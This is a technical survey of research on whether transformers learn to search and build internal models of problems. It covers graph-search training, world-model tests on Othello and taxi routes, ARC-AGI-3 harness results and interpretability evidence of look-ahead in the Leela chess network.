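*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) tested whether a transformer learns to search when it has practically unlimited training data of the right kind. Each problem consists of a directed graph without cycles, a start node, and a goal node reachable from it. The network must output the next node on a path to the goal in one forward pass.

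This is the same as finding a proof in a very simple logic. Suppose Alice is a mammal and the goal is to prove that she can shiver. The rules are that mammals have fur, mammals are warm-blooded, anything with fur sheds, and anything warm-blooded can shiver. The correct next step is "Alice is warm-blooded". "Alice has fur" also follows from the rules, but it leads only to "Alice sheds".

The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead. Let P be the path to the goal and S₁, S₂ and so on the paths from the start that otherwise share no nodes with it. Then

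lookahead = min(length of P, length of the longest Sᵢ).

A solver can identify the right move by following the right branch to the goal, or by following all the wrong branches until they end. The lookahead is the shorter of these two distances. In Alice's case, both are two moves. If the goal were ten moves away and the only wrong branch ended after one move, the lookahead would be one.

They trained six-layer networks on up to 883 million examples, with at most 41 nodes per graph, and varied the kind of graph.

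| Training graphs | Construction | Performance on new graphs |
|---|---|---|
| naive | random edges, with at most four leading into any node | low accuracy on larger lookaheads, such as 5 |
| star | chains leading out from the start, with the goal at the end of one | reasonable on balanced graphs, worse on naive ones |
| balanced | all lookaheads equally common, with extra nodes and edges to defeat shortcuts | almost perfect on all three kinds |

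Nearly all of the naive graphs have a lookahead of 1 or 2, even though they look like a fair sample. A network trained on them therefore rarely encounters a problem that requires searching further. The balanced construction also removes giveaways. In a star, for instance, the start is the only node that no edge leads into, so it can add a chain of nodes leading to the start.

With the right training data, a small transformer can learn to search. But another network, trained only on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12, succeeded at lookaheads of 13 and 14 but no higher.

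To find out why, the researchers changed individual attention weights to see which affected the answer, then altered parts of the input to see what those weights depended on. In almost all the examples they analysed from the successful networks, they found an algorithm they call *path-merging*. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, that set can absorb the set of a node at its edge. Here is the best case for a chain of eight nodes, A → B → C → D → E → F → G → H.

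| Stage | Node whose set A absorbs | Nodes A is known to reach, including itself | Moves covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| edges read | none | A, B | 1 |
| first merge | B, with {B, C} | A, B, C | 2 |
| second merge | C, with {C, D, E} | A, B, C, D, E | 4 |
| third merge | E, with {E, F, G, H} | A to H | 7 |

The other nodes' sets grow at the same time. A search that advanced one move per layer would need seven layers to get from A to H, while merging doubles the distance covered with each layer. Merging is essentially the doubling method from the log-depth proof, and the model learned it in training without being given it.

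The trained networks didn't always merge the largest sets available. They had more layers than their training problems needed, so training didn't require every merge to be as large as possible. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 therefore learned a search procedure that was only efficient enough for those problems, and it failed at lookaheads not far above 12.

Path-merging meets only some of the criteria for search from the first section. After receiving the graph, the network works out which nodes are reachable, so it isn't recalling stored answers. But it does the same amount of computation for a lookahead of 2 as for one of 12, which is unavoidable in a single pass.

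The researchers trained an eight-layer network from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, giving every run 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the proportion of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. The researchers then fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and varied the size of the network. Bigger networks reached a mediocre partial solution sooner, but network size had no clear relation to how much training it took to find the full solution. Changing to an architecture closer to that of current language models didn't help, and a version of the task in English sentences gave similar results.

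Intermediate steps made the task easier to express, but learning it still got harder as graphs grew. In one test, the network was given the graph and the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and had to predict the next node. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that they had no overall advantage. The other test, *selection-inference*, split each step in two: choose a visited node that has an unvisited child, then name the child. Here too, a bigger network didn't help.

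The paper's conclusion that future transformers will not solve search with standard training goes well beyond its evidence, which comes from small networks trained only on graph problems. The researchers acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently, as might networks that are trained on easy problems first or that run the same layers repeatedly. I would take the result as a warning against assuming that scale alone fixes search, not as a forecast about models with billions of parameters trained on large amounts of human writing.

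### How training on correct answers can go wrong

Saparov and colleagues asked for only a single move, but language models usually learn to write whole solutions. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a simple task on which learning to write the whole solution stops models from learning the first move.

Their *path-star* graph has several separate chains leading out from the start. For example, it might have two chains, S → A → B → C and S → D → E → F. The prompt lists the edges in random order and gives S as the start and F as the goal, so the right answer is S, D, E, F. Training on this task goes wrong in stages.

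1. In ordinary next-token training, or *teacher-forcing*, the network always sees the correct answer so far, whatever it would have written itself.
2. To predict E, it can therefore read D in the answer and find the edge that leaves D. It can find F from E in the same way, without looking at the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.
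3. Once the network has learned this shortcut, it predicts E and F correctly, and those tokens no longer push it to learn anything about planning.
4. Only D still requires planning. The network has to trace the path back from F to E to D inside one forward pass, but the only feedback is whether D was right. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes this as an early decision with too little training signal.
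5. At test time nobody supplies D. The network has no good way to choose between A and D, but once it has chosen, it can follow that chain correctly to the end.

Guessing the first node would succeed half the time with two chains and a tenth of the time with ten. Bachmann and Nagarajan observed the failure in a transformer and in Mamba, a different type of network, on new graphs of the same kind as the training graphs.

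This problem differs from the familiar one of small errors adding up. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens contains a mistake about 87% of the time. A program that checks the work and backtracks might correct those mistakes, because the model's individual predictions are good, but it couldn't recover a plan from a model that never learned to make the crucial choice.

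The task is easy to solve backwards because every node except S has exactly one edge leading into it, so a solver can start at F and follow the edges back to S. If the answer were written in reverse, each token would be a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried *teacherless* training, in which the network predicts several future tokens without seeing the correct ones before them. This avoided the failure in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method didn't work consistently but still counts it as evidence that teacher-forcing causes the failure.

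A network that Saparov and colleagues trained on similar star graphs supports the same conclusion. It had to produce only the first move, so none of the training signal went to easy later tokens, and it did reasonably well even on balanced graphs. However, it could also read the prompt in both directions, so the difference in training may not be the only reason it did well.

### Training on the search itself

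If a clean solution leaves out the work of finding it, one remedy is to train the model on that work. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* with Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example in their format, in which the player must use 2, 3 and 5 once each to reach 10.

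A depth-first program first tries 2 × 5 = 10. This hits the target but leaves the 3 unused, and both 10 + 3 = 13 and 10 − 3 = 7 miss. The program goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 6 + 5 = 11 and 6 − 5 = 1. Finally, it tries 2 + 3 = 5 and then 5 + 5 = 10. The training text includes the failed attempts as well as the solution.

Gandhi and colleagues generated searches for 500,000 four-number problems, using 12 variants of breadth-first and depth-first search. They trained a 250-million-parameter network from scratch on the text of these searches, and an identical network on only the shortest solutions. Only about 57% of the searches found an answer, so the first network was trained on far fewer correct solutions. It still solved 51% of new problems, while the second solved 26%.

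Part of this gain comes from having more attempts. The search-trained network gets credit if a correct solution appears anywhere in its text, while the other network writes only one solution. But the purpose of search is to make use of several attempts, and this network also had to work out every successor itself, making about two arithmetic errors per search. Further training that rewarded correct answers let the networks solve 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the hand-written strategies had solved.

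A puzzle with four numbers has at most 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences of operations, which an ordinary program could check almost instantly. The hand-written strategies failed on some puzzles because they pruned heavily. Even with this pruning, a written search for five numbers could run to 60,000 tokens, far beyond this network's limit of 4,096.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, use no example searches. Their agent explores a hidden tree. Every node has either k children or none, and the goal is one of the childless nodes. At each step the agent sees where it is and whether it has hit a dead end, then moves down to a child or back up. It receives a reward only for reaching the goal.

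They first construct a transformer that performs depth-first search with two attention heads. One head tracks which children of the current node the agent has already tried and makes those moves less likely. The other registers the outcome and makes moving back up the tree more likely after a dead end. They then prove that reinforcement learning can produce this mechanism if training starts with trees one level deep and continues with trees two levels deep. The resulting agent also succeeds on deeper trees. If the goal is more common in some branches than in others, and later rewards count for less, the agent learns to try the branches where the goal is more common first.

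This is the strongest positive result about learning, because it proves that a specific kind of training finds a search that generalises. The proof relies on several simplifications. The researchers fixed many of the transformer's weights at zero, the trees are regular and have no loops, the environment labels every dead end, and the lessons come in an order chosen to help the agent learn. The search it learns is complete, but may take too many steps to be feasible. A tree with three children per node and ten levels has 59,049 possible places for the goal, and when they are equally likely, a depth-first search has to visit about half of them on average.

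Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied models closer to the ones people use. They further trained Qwen3 models, which had already learned from a large amount of text, on written searches. Each problem gives some resources, a goal and conversion rules, such as turning one A and one B into one D. Here the model has to work out successors from the rules, as in the jug puzzle. It writes down each state it reaches, marks it as new or already visited, and finishes with a plan. Their software can generate searches forwards from the starting resources and backwards from the goal, in breadth-first or depth-first order, but the experiments use only forward searches.

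A 4-billion-parameter model, trained on both orders without labels, gave a valid search and a correct plan on 99.2% of new problems. Models trained on only one order did about equally well. When the researchers sampled eight answers per problem, the mixed model produced at least one correct search of each type on 94.5% of problems, so it had not merged the two methods into one.

Across 24,000 answers from models at different sizes and stages of training, 92% of first mistakes occurred while the model was recording a state as new or visited. Usually it had applied the right rule but misjudged whether it had visited the state before. Correcting one mistake of this kind and letting the model continue raised its success rate from 16.5% to 45.4%.

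These results weaken the pessimistic reading of the findings by Saparov and colleagues, whose small networks had trouble with depth-first steps. However, the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems. The searches were also short, with about 39 newly found states per answer up to its end or first mistake. If mistakes kept occurring at the rate implied by 99.2% accuracy, a search 100 times as long would be correct only about 45% of the time.

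### Can express, can learn, has learned

Transformers *can express* a search if there are weights that carry it out, and they *can learn* it if some training procedure finds such weights. A particular model *has learned* it if training has given that model such weights. If a model has learned to search, then transformers can both learn and express search, but the reverse inferences fail.

Saparov and colleagues' larger graphs illustrate the gap between what a transformer can express and what it learns from training. With perfect merging, eight layers could cover paths of more than 100 moves, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain why training stopped working on those graphs. The path-star task illustrates the gap more clearly, because a tiny change in what the network has to predict makes the same problem easy. Failures like these are evidence against the training method used, and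 another method may succeed.

A model may be able to learn to search without having learned to, and this distinction is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues showed that Qwen3 models search competently after training on hundreds of millions of tokens of written searches. Their result doesn't establish whether the same models searched before that training, or whether they would search on a problem in a different format. The developers of a commercial chatbot may have trained it on anything from school mathematics to the output of planning programs, so someone has to examine that model to find out whether it searches.

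## Do language models build a model of the problem?

A solver can't search without knowing what each move leads to. In the reachability tasks of the previous section, the prompt listed every move, but a solver usually has to work out the resulting states from rules or experience. So before asking whether a language model searches, it makes sense to check whether it tracks states and knows which moves each one allows.

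### A board inside a network

The best-known early evidence comes from Othello, a game on an 8×8 board. Players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which changes the trapped discs to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares without the board, the disc colours or the rules.

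On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training text every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activity. The best probe misread about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether this information affected the output, the researchers edited the activity, as in the Sokoban experiments, until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones,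 from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

These probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes work if they label discs "mine" and "yours", from the view of the player whose turn it is, instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

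Othello-GPT therefore has part of a model of the problem. It tracks the state of the board and predicts legal moves, but it has no goal because it was trained on random games.

### When two histories lead to the same state

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that doesn't require access to a network's internals. The test uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, by which two histories in a system with finitely many states lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

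In a simple example, a town has two streets running east–west and two running north–south, all two-way, which cross at four corners. A driver who starts at the south-west corner can reach the north-east corner by going north and then east, or east and then north. A model that knows the map should allow the same continuations after either route, but a faulty model might allow different ones.

| Continuation from the north-east corner | Legal? | After "north, east" | After "east, north" |
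|---|---|---|---|
| west, south | yes | model allows it | model allows it |
| south, north | yes | model allows it | model allows it |
| south, west | yes | model allows it | model rejects it |

The last row is a *compression* error, because the model treats one corner as two different places. The opposite mistake, treating two corners as the same place, is a *distinction* error. For example, going north from the start leads to the north-west corner, and going east leads to the south-east one. The driver can continue east only from the north-west corner, so a model that allows the same continuations from both corners makes a distinction error.

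The faulty model in the table would pass a simpler test that checked only whether its next turn was legal. Such tests can be very easy to pass. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 slots high, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

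The researchers applied the test to transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. They took start and end points from real taxi rides and generated the routes between them on a map of 4,580 junctions. One transformer learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

All three networks did well on ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and probes identified the current junction more than 90% of the time. The shortest-path network found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and end points. The researchers then added detours by randomly replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

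| Training routes | Same-state pairs treated consistently | Valid routes, no detours | 10% of turns replaced | 50% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| shortest paths with traffic | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path network behaves like amortised search. It learned good routes, but its training data rarely showed a car off those routes, so its directions failed after a detour. A person with a map would plan a new route from wherever they were.

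The researchers wrote a program that reconstructed the map implied by the networks' directions, adding a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real map. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. About 20% of the routes used for that map were invalid, because their start and end points were less typical than in the earlier tests. But mistakes alone don't explain the result, because when the researchers put random errors into the same share of correct routes, the map looked much more like Manhattan.

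The random-walk network handled detours well even though it treated only half of the same-state pairs consistently. One reason may be that the compression test is strict. For each pair, the test sampled 30 continuations of one history and failed the pair if the network gave any turn in them a probability of 1% or less after the other history. If each continuation were 50 turns long and the network had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each turn, about 78% of pairs would fail. A network can therefore fail this test and still have a map good enough for most journeys.

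Variety in the training data also seems to matter in Othello. Othello-GPT trained on random games treated 98% of pairs of move sequences leading to the same position consistently, while a version trained on championship games did so for 0%. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves with other legal ones, the championship-trained version completed only 5% of games without an illegal move. It had learned from far fewer games, so the difference may come from the amount of data as well as its variety.

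### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network might have a model that works for its training task but not for related questions. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* The transformer predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

According to Newton, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The researchers trained the network further to predict these forces and applied it to five samples of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Each sample gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The researchers repeated the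 procedure with a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law all five times.

An orbit carries almost no information about the planet's own mass, since light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path around a sun. The researchers partly addressed this problem by giving the network two known forces from each test system, so that only the distance was left to vary.

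A stronger objection is that the network may have had a different model of orbits. Kepler predicted orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that transformers can learn either approach. When training builds in simple assumptions, such as that nearby positions are similar, transformers that see only a few recent positions learn a force-based model, while those that see a long history learn a geometric one. The original network had to learn from scratch which of its 7,000 position tokens per coordinate were neighbours. Its failure therefore comes partly from how the researchers trained it and doesn't show that transformers can't learn Newton's law.

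The same researchers tested Othello networks on new tasks and found that they tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. When one network was trained to reproduce the board, it often got some squares wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the correct set of legal moves. This is consistent with Othello-GPT's success on the same-state test, because that test concerned legal moves, which the model had learned to predict. What the networks learned still transferred to some extent. A transformer that had first learned Othello was 96% accurate at identifying which colour had more discs, compared with 75% for one that hadn't.

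### What carries over to general language models

Most of these experiments used networks that learned a single subject from sequences alone. A commercial language model is also trained on rulebooks, descriptions of cities and physics textbooks, and it can write down the current state as it works, so the percentages above are weak evidence about it. But for either kind of model, legal moves and accurate probes don't show that the model treats the same state the same way each time.

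Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements were consistent with each set. GPT-4 gave matching answers for only 21% of these pairs, and the best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, did so for 53%.

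The 2025 study also ran a small test on three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five simulated solar systems, along with ten of the forces, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The results were mostly poor, though the prompt didn't say that the missing numbers were forces. All three models are now well behind the best ones.

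Compression errors matter a great deal for search because remembering visited states saves work only if the solver recognises them when it arrives by a new route. Most of the Qwen3 models' first mistakes in the previous section were similar to compression errors.

### Finding the rules by playing

In the experiments so far, the rules were the same in training and testing. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. It has 135 games, 25 of them public, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on learning unknown environments by writing programs for them.

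Each game takes place on a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what they control and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, of which the first is easy and later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, reports that people solved every game and describes how the designers tried to prevent shortcuts. They rejected games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that luck wouldn't get anyone past the later levels.

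To score a level, the number of actions a person needs is divided by the number the system needs, and the result is squared and capped. If a person needs 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. At launch, the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

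Thinking between actions does not affect the score, so a solver with an accurate model of the problem can test plans internally without penalty, while a solver without one has to test them in the game. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of how quickly a system learns the successor function, although it also depends on how well the system plans.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. The first four in this table come from ARC Prize's own test setup, which treats all developers' models alike.

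| Model | Month reported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September | 99.9% |

### Where the problem model is kept

A *harness* is the program that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

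Astra has the same weights in both harnesses, so its model of a new game can't be in the weights alone. It builds much of that model while playing and keeps it in whatever text or reasoning survives between moves. In the Standard harness, it has to work out again anything it left out of its notes.

Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of thinking per move. The extra score didn't come from more computation, since the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens on games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same reasoning setting. In the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers requested. In the Provider Adapter, they never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to "none". However, outsiders can't see what the preserved reasoning contains.

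GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed.

ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare developers, and thinks a future general AI should succeed under its conditions. But the Provider Adapter is a reasonable test too of whether a language model can build a model of the problem at all, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

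Some of Astra's notes look very much like the parts of a search problem.

| Astra's note | Part of the problem model |
|---|---|
| "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" | a state: time, position, what the player is carrying and direction |
| "rotate=(49,18)" | a move: the place to click to rotate something |
| "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" | a path: three changes in order |

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Together, these programs are a full model of the problem, although the code did some of the computation for Astra.

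### Many local rules or one coherent model?

Vafa and colleagues cite two studies, one of an Othello network and one of arithmetic in language models. Both found a "bag of heuristics" inside the network, meaning separate rules that each work in some situations, instead of one consistent model.

The two descriptions can overlap. An Othello program could have a separate rule for every square and every direction in which a move might trap discs. If these rules covered every case and never conflicted, the program would have a perfect successor function. Search depends on whether the rules stay complete and consistent in situations that training didn't cover. The rules learned by Othello-GPT trained on random games mostly did, but those learned by the shortest-path taxi network didn't.

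Astra's efficient play is some evidence that it has coherent models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, since a patchy set of rules would probably cause more false starts. In the Provider Adapter, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve.

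Evidence also suggests that some of this skill depends on familiar material. In an early test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Claude Opus 5 did much better on ARC-AGI-3, but Anthropic developed the model after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

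Low scores may not always mean that a system has failed to learn the rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. A system that can't pick out objects in a grid of numbers has no objects to apply rules to. Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% with a custom harness suggests that perception isn't the whole problem, unless the harness also handled perception.

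The best current models seem able to build a coherent problem model of a small, unfamiliar game, as long as they can keep their work between moves. This is a much stronger result than the earlier networks achieved. But ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and predictable outcomes, so a player can learn a lot from a single try. The same-state test would be a useful further check. An experimenter could bring Astra to the same position in a game by two routes and see whether it predicts the same results for every move.

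## Is there search inside the network?

GPT-6 Astra kept much of its model of the ARC-AGI-3 problems in notes and saved reasoning. A single forward pass is harder to observe because the model hasn't written anything yet. A network can reach the right answer by comparing possible moves or by giving a learned response, so researchers have to examine its internal activity to tell which it did.

### Reading a network and altering it

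The Sokoban and Othello researchers used probes to read information from a network's activity. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and it can also measure something other than what researchers intended. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), a forum post, gives the example of a probe on a chess network that seems to measure the king's safety. It could instead be measuring the number of pieces on the board, because the two are strongly correlated.

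*Activation patching* tests which internal activity a network uses to produce its answer. The researcher runs the network on an original input and on a copy with a small change that alters the right answer. They then run the original again, but overwrite one part of the internal activity with the matching part from the altered run and let the remaining layers continue. If the output changes a lot, the overwritten part carried something the answer depended on.

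Patching results can mislead too. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studies how a chess transformer represents pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. Changing the network's activity along a "pin" direction changed its evaluation of the position. But two control experiments, one using a placebo direction for a broader concept, made this result harder to interpret.

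### A circuit that climbs a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) used these tools in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* on a network small enough to explain in some detail. They trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt gives the tree's edges, a goal and the root, and the network writes the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

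The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer stores each node's parent alongside the node and copies the goal to the position where the network will predict its next token. In each later layer, an attention head (a part of the layer that moves information between positions) looks up the parent of the node it has just reached. If the path is A → B → C → G, the second layer finds C, the third finds B and the fourth finds A. The network can then predict B as the node after A.

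To test this account, the researchers swapped a head's output between different trees. If the third layer supplies the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position. The network performed nearly as well after these swaps, for paths of up to five edges.

The network's six layers can climb at most five edges. For longer paths, the network runs the same procedure from several other nodes at once. It stores the pieces of path at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and joins pieces that overlap, much like the path-merging networks described earlier. Overwriting the stored pieces made no difference on paths of up to four edges, but made a clear difference on paths of more than five. As a fallback, the network favours children of the current node that have children of their own. This is a sensible guess,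 since a node without children is a dead end unless it is the goal.

This is a real algorithm, and the network's answers depend on it. But it never has to compare alternatives, because every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent. The path-star task was easy to solve backwards for the same reason. Brinkmann and colleagues say their results don't show that transformers can reason in general, and they analysed only prompts that listed the edges in one order.

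The circuit does illustrate an obstacle that NicholasKees and janus had pointed out. Transformers don't share weights between layers, so they have to learn a repeated step separately for each layer that uses it. Brinkmann's network learned to look up a parent in five consecutive layers. A more complicated step, such as evaluating a chess position, would be much harder to learn that many times.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

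Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine in which a network suggests moves and an ordinary program uses the suggestions to search through future positions. The network learns from the results of these searches, so it is a case of amortised search. Without the search program, the network uses one forward pass per move and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network looks ahead within that single pass.

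The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself could not, which left about 22,500.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

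This is easy to test in Leela because each of the 64 squares is a separate position in its input. The researchers made small changes to each puzzle that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched one square at a time. On average, patching the square of the player's second move in the tenth layer reduced the probability of the right first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among squares with no obvious role was, on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

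Some attention heads carry information between the squares of different moves. One head in the twelfth layer often moves information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. The researchers set the number that controls this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18% in the probability the network gives the correct move.

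Other heads match how pieces move, such as knight heads, which connect squares a knight's move apart. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the square of the player's second move. This had at least as large an effect in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other types of piece had little effect.

A probe that was given the square of the player's first move predicted with 92% accuracy where the second move would land. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

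This is strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in these positions. But the puzzles are only 2.5% of the original set, and many involve a sacrifice. The opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture the piece, in 83% of these puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

### Calculation or pattern recognition?

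Commenters on a forum post by Jenner (2024) debated what these results mean. One argued that Leela may have learned patterns that span several moves. For example, it could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It could also have learned exceptions, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check. A network with this pattern would also need information about h4, so patching that square would damage its answer.

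On this view, the difference would appear in positions unlike any in the training data. A network that calculates could find that the bishop blocks the check even without training on that defence, while one that relies on patterns would miss it.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between pattern recognition and look-ahead. A network could learn a checkmate for one set of squares, for a whole file, for any rook, or for any piece that traps another, and each broader pattern is more like a general procedure. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because the heads his team found work across a wide range of positions. The commenter considered all of these pattern recognition, however broad, and used "look-ahead" only for playing through the moves and seeing what is there.

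In September 2024, the commenter published a test of this idea using chess compositions, artificial problems that tend not to look like positions from real games. They started with 193,704 compositions and kept 1,895 ordinary chess problems with only one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them. The commenter then looked at Leela's other output, its estimate of who will win.

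| Comparison | What calculation would predict | What Leela did |
|---|---|---|
| short and long checkmates | longer ones are harder | solved longer ones more often |
| checkmates it solved and didn't solve | much more confidence in the solved ones | gave White about a 40% chance of winning in solved ones and 30% in unsolved ones |
| solved puzzles in which White has much less material | high confidence despite the deficit | average winning chance fell to about zero |

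The critic concluded that calculation can't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, but accepted that it might occasionally help. One of the Leela researchers replied that many of the problems may be too hard for the network, and that it could have picked a natural-looking first move without detecting why it wins. The original study had tried to exclude such cases by removing puzzles that the weaker network got right. The researcher also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength.

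The two sets of results are compatible, since Leela could look ahead in some tactical positions and rely on patterns in most others. The test of length is the weakest of the three. The critic suggested that shorter problems have more surprising first moves, and if so, length is a poor measure of how hard the first move is to find.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give another reason to be careful about judging look-ahead from a network's output. They worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, Leela's top choice was the right move at some middle layer but a different move after the last layer. Leela showed the same signs of look-ahead in these "forgotten" puzzles, although patching had somewhat smaller effects.

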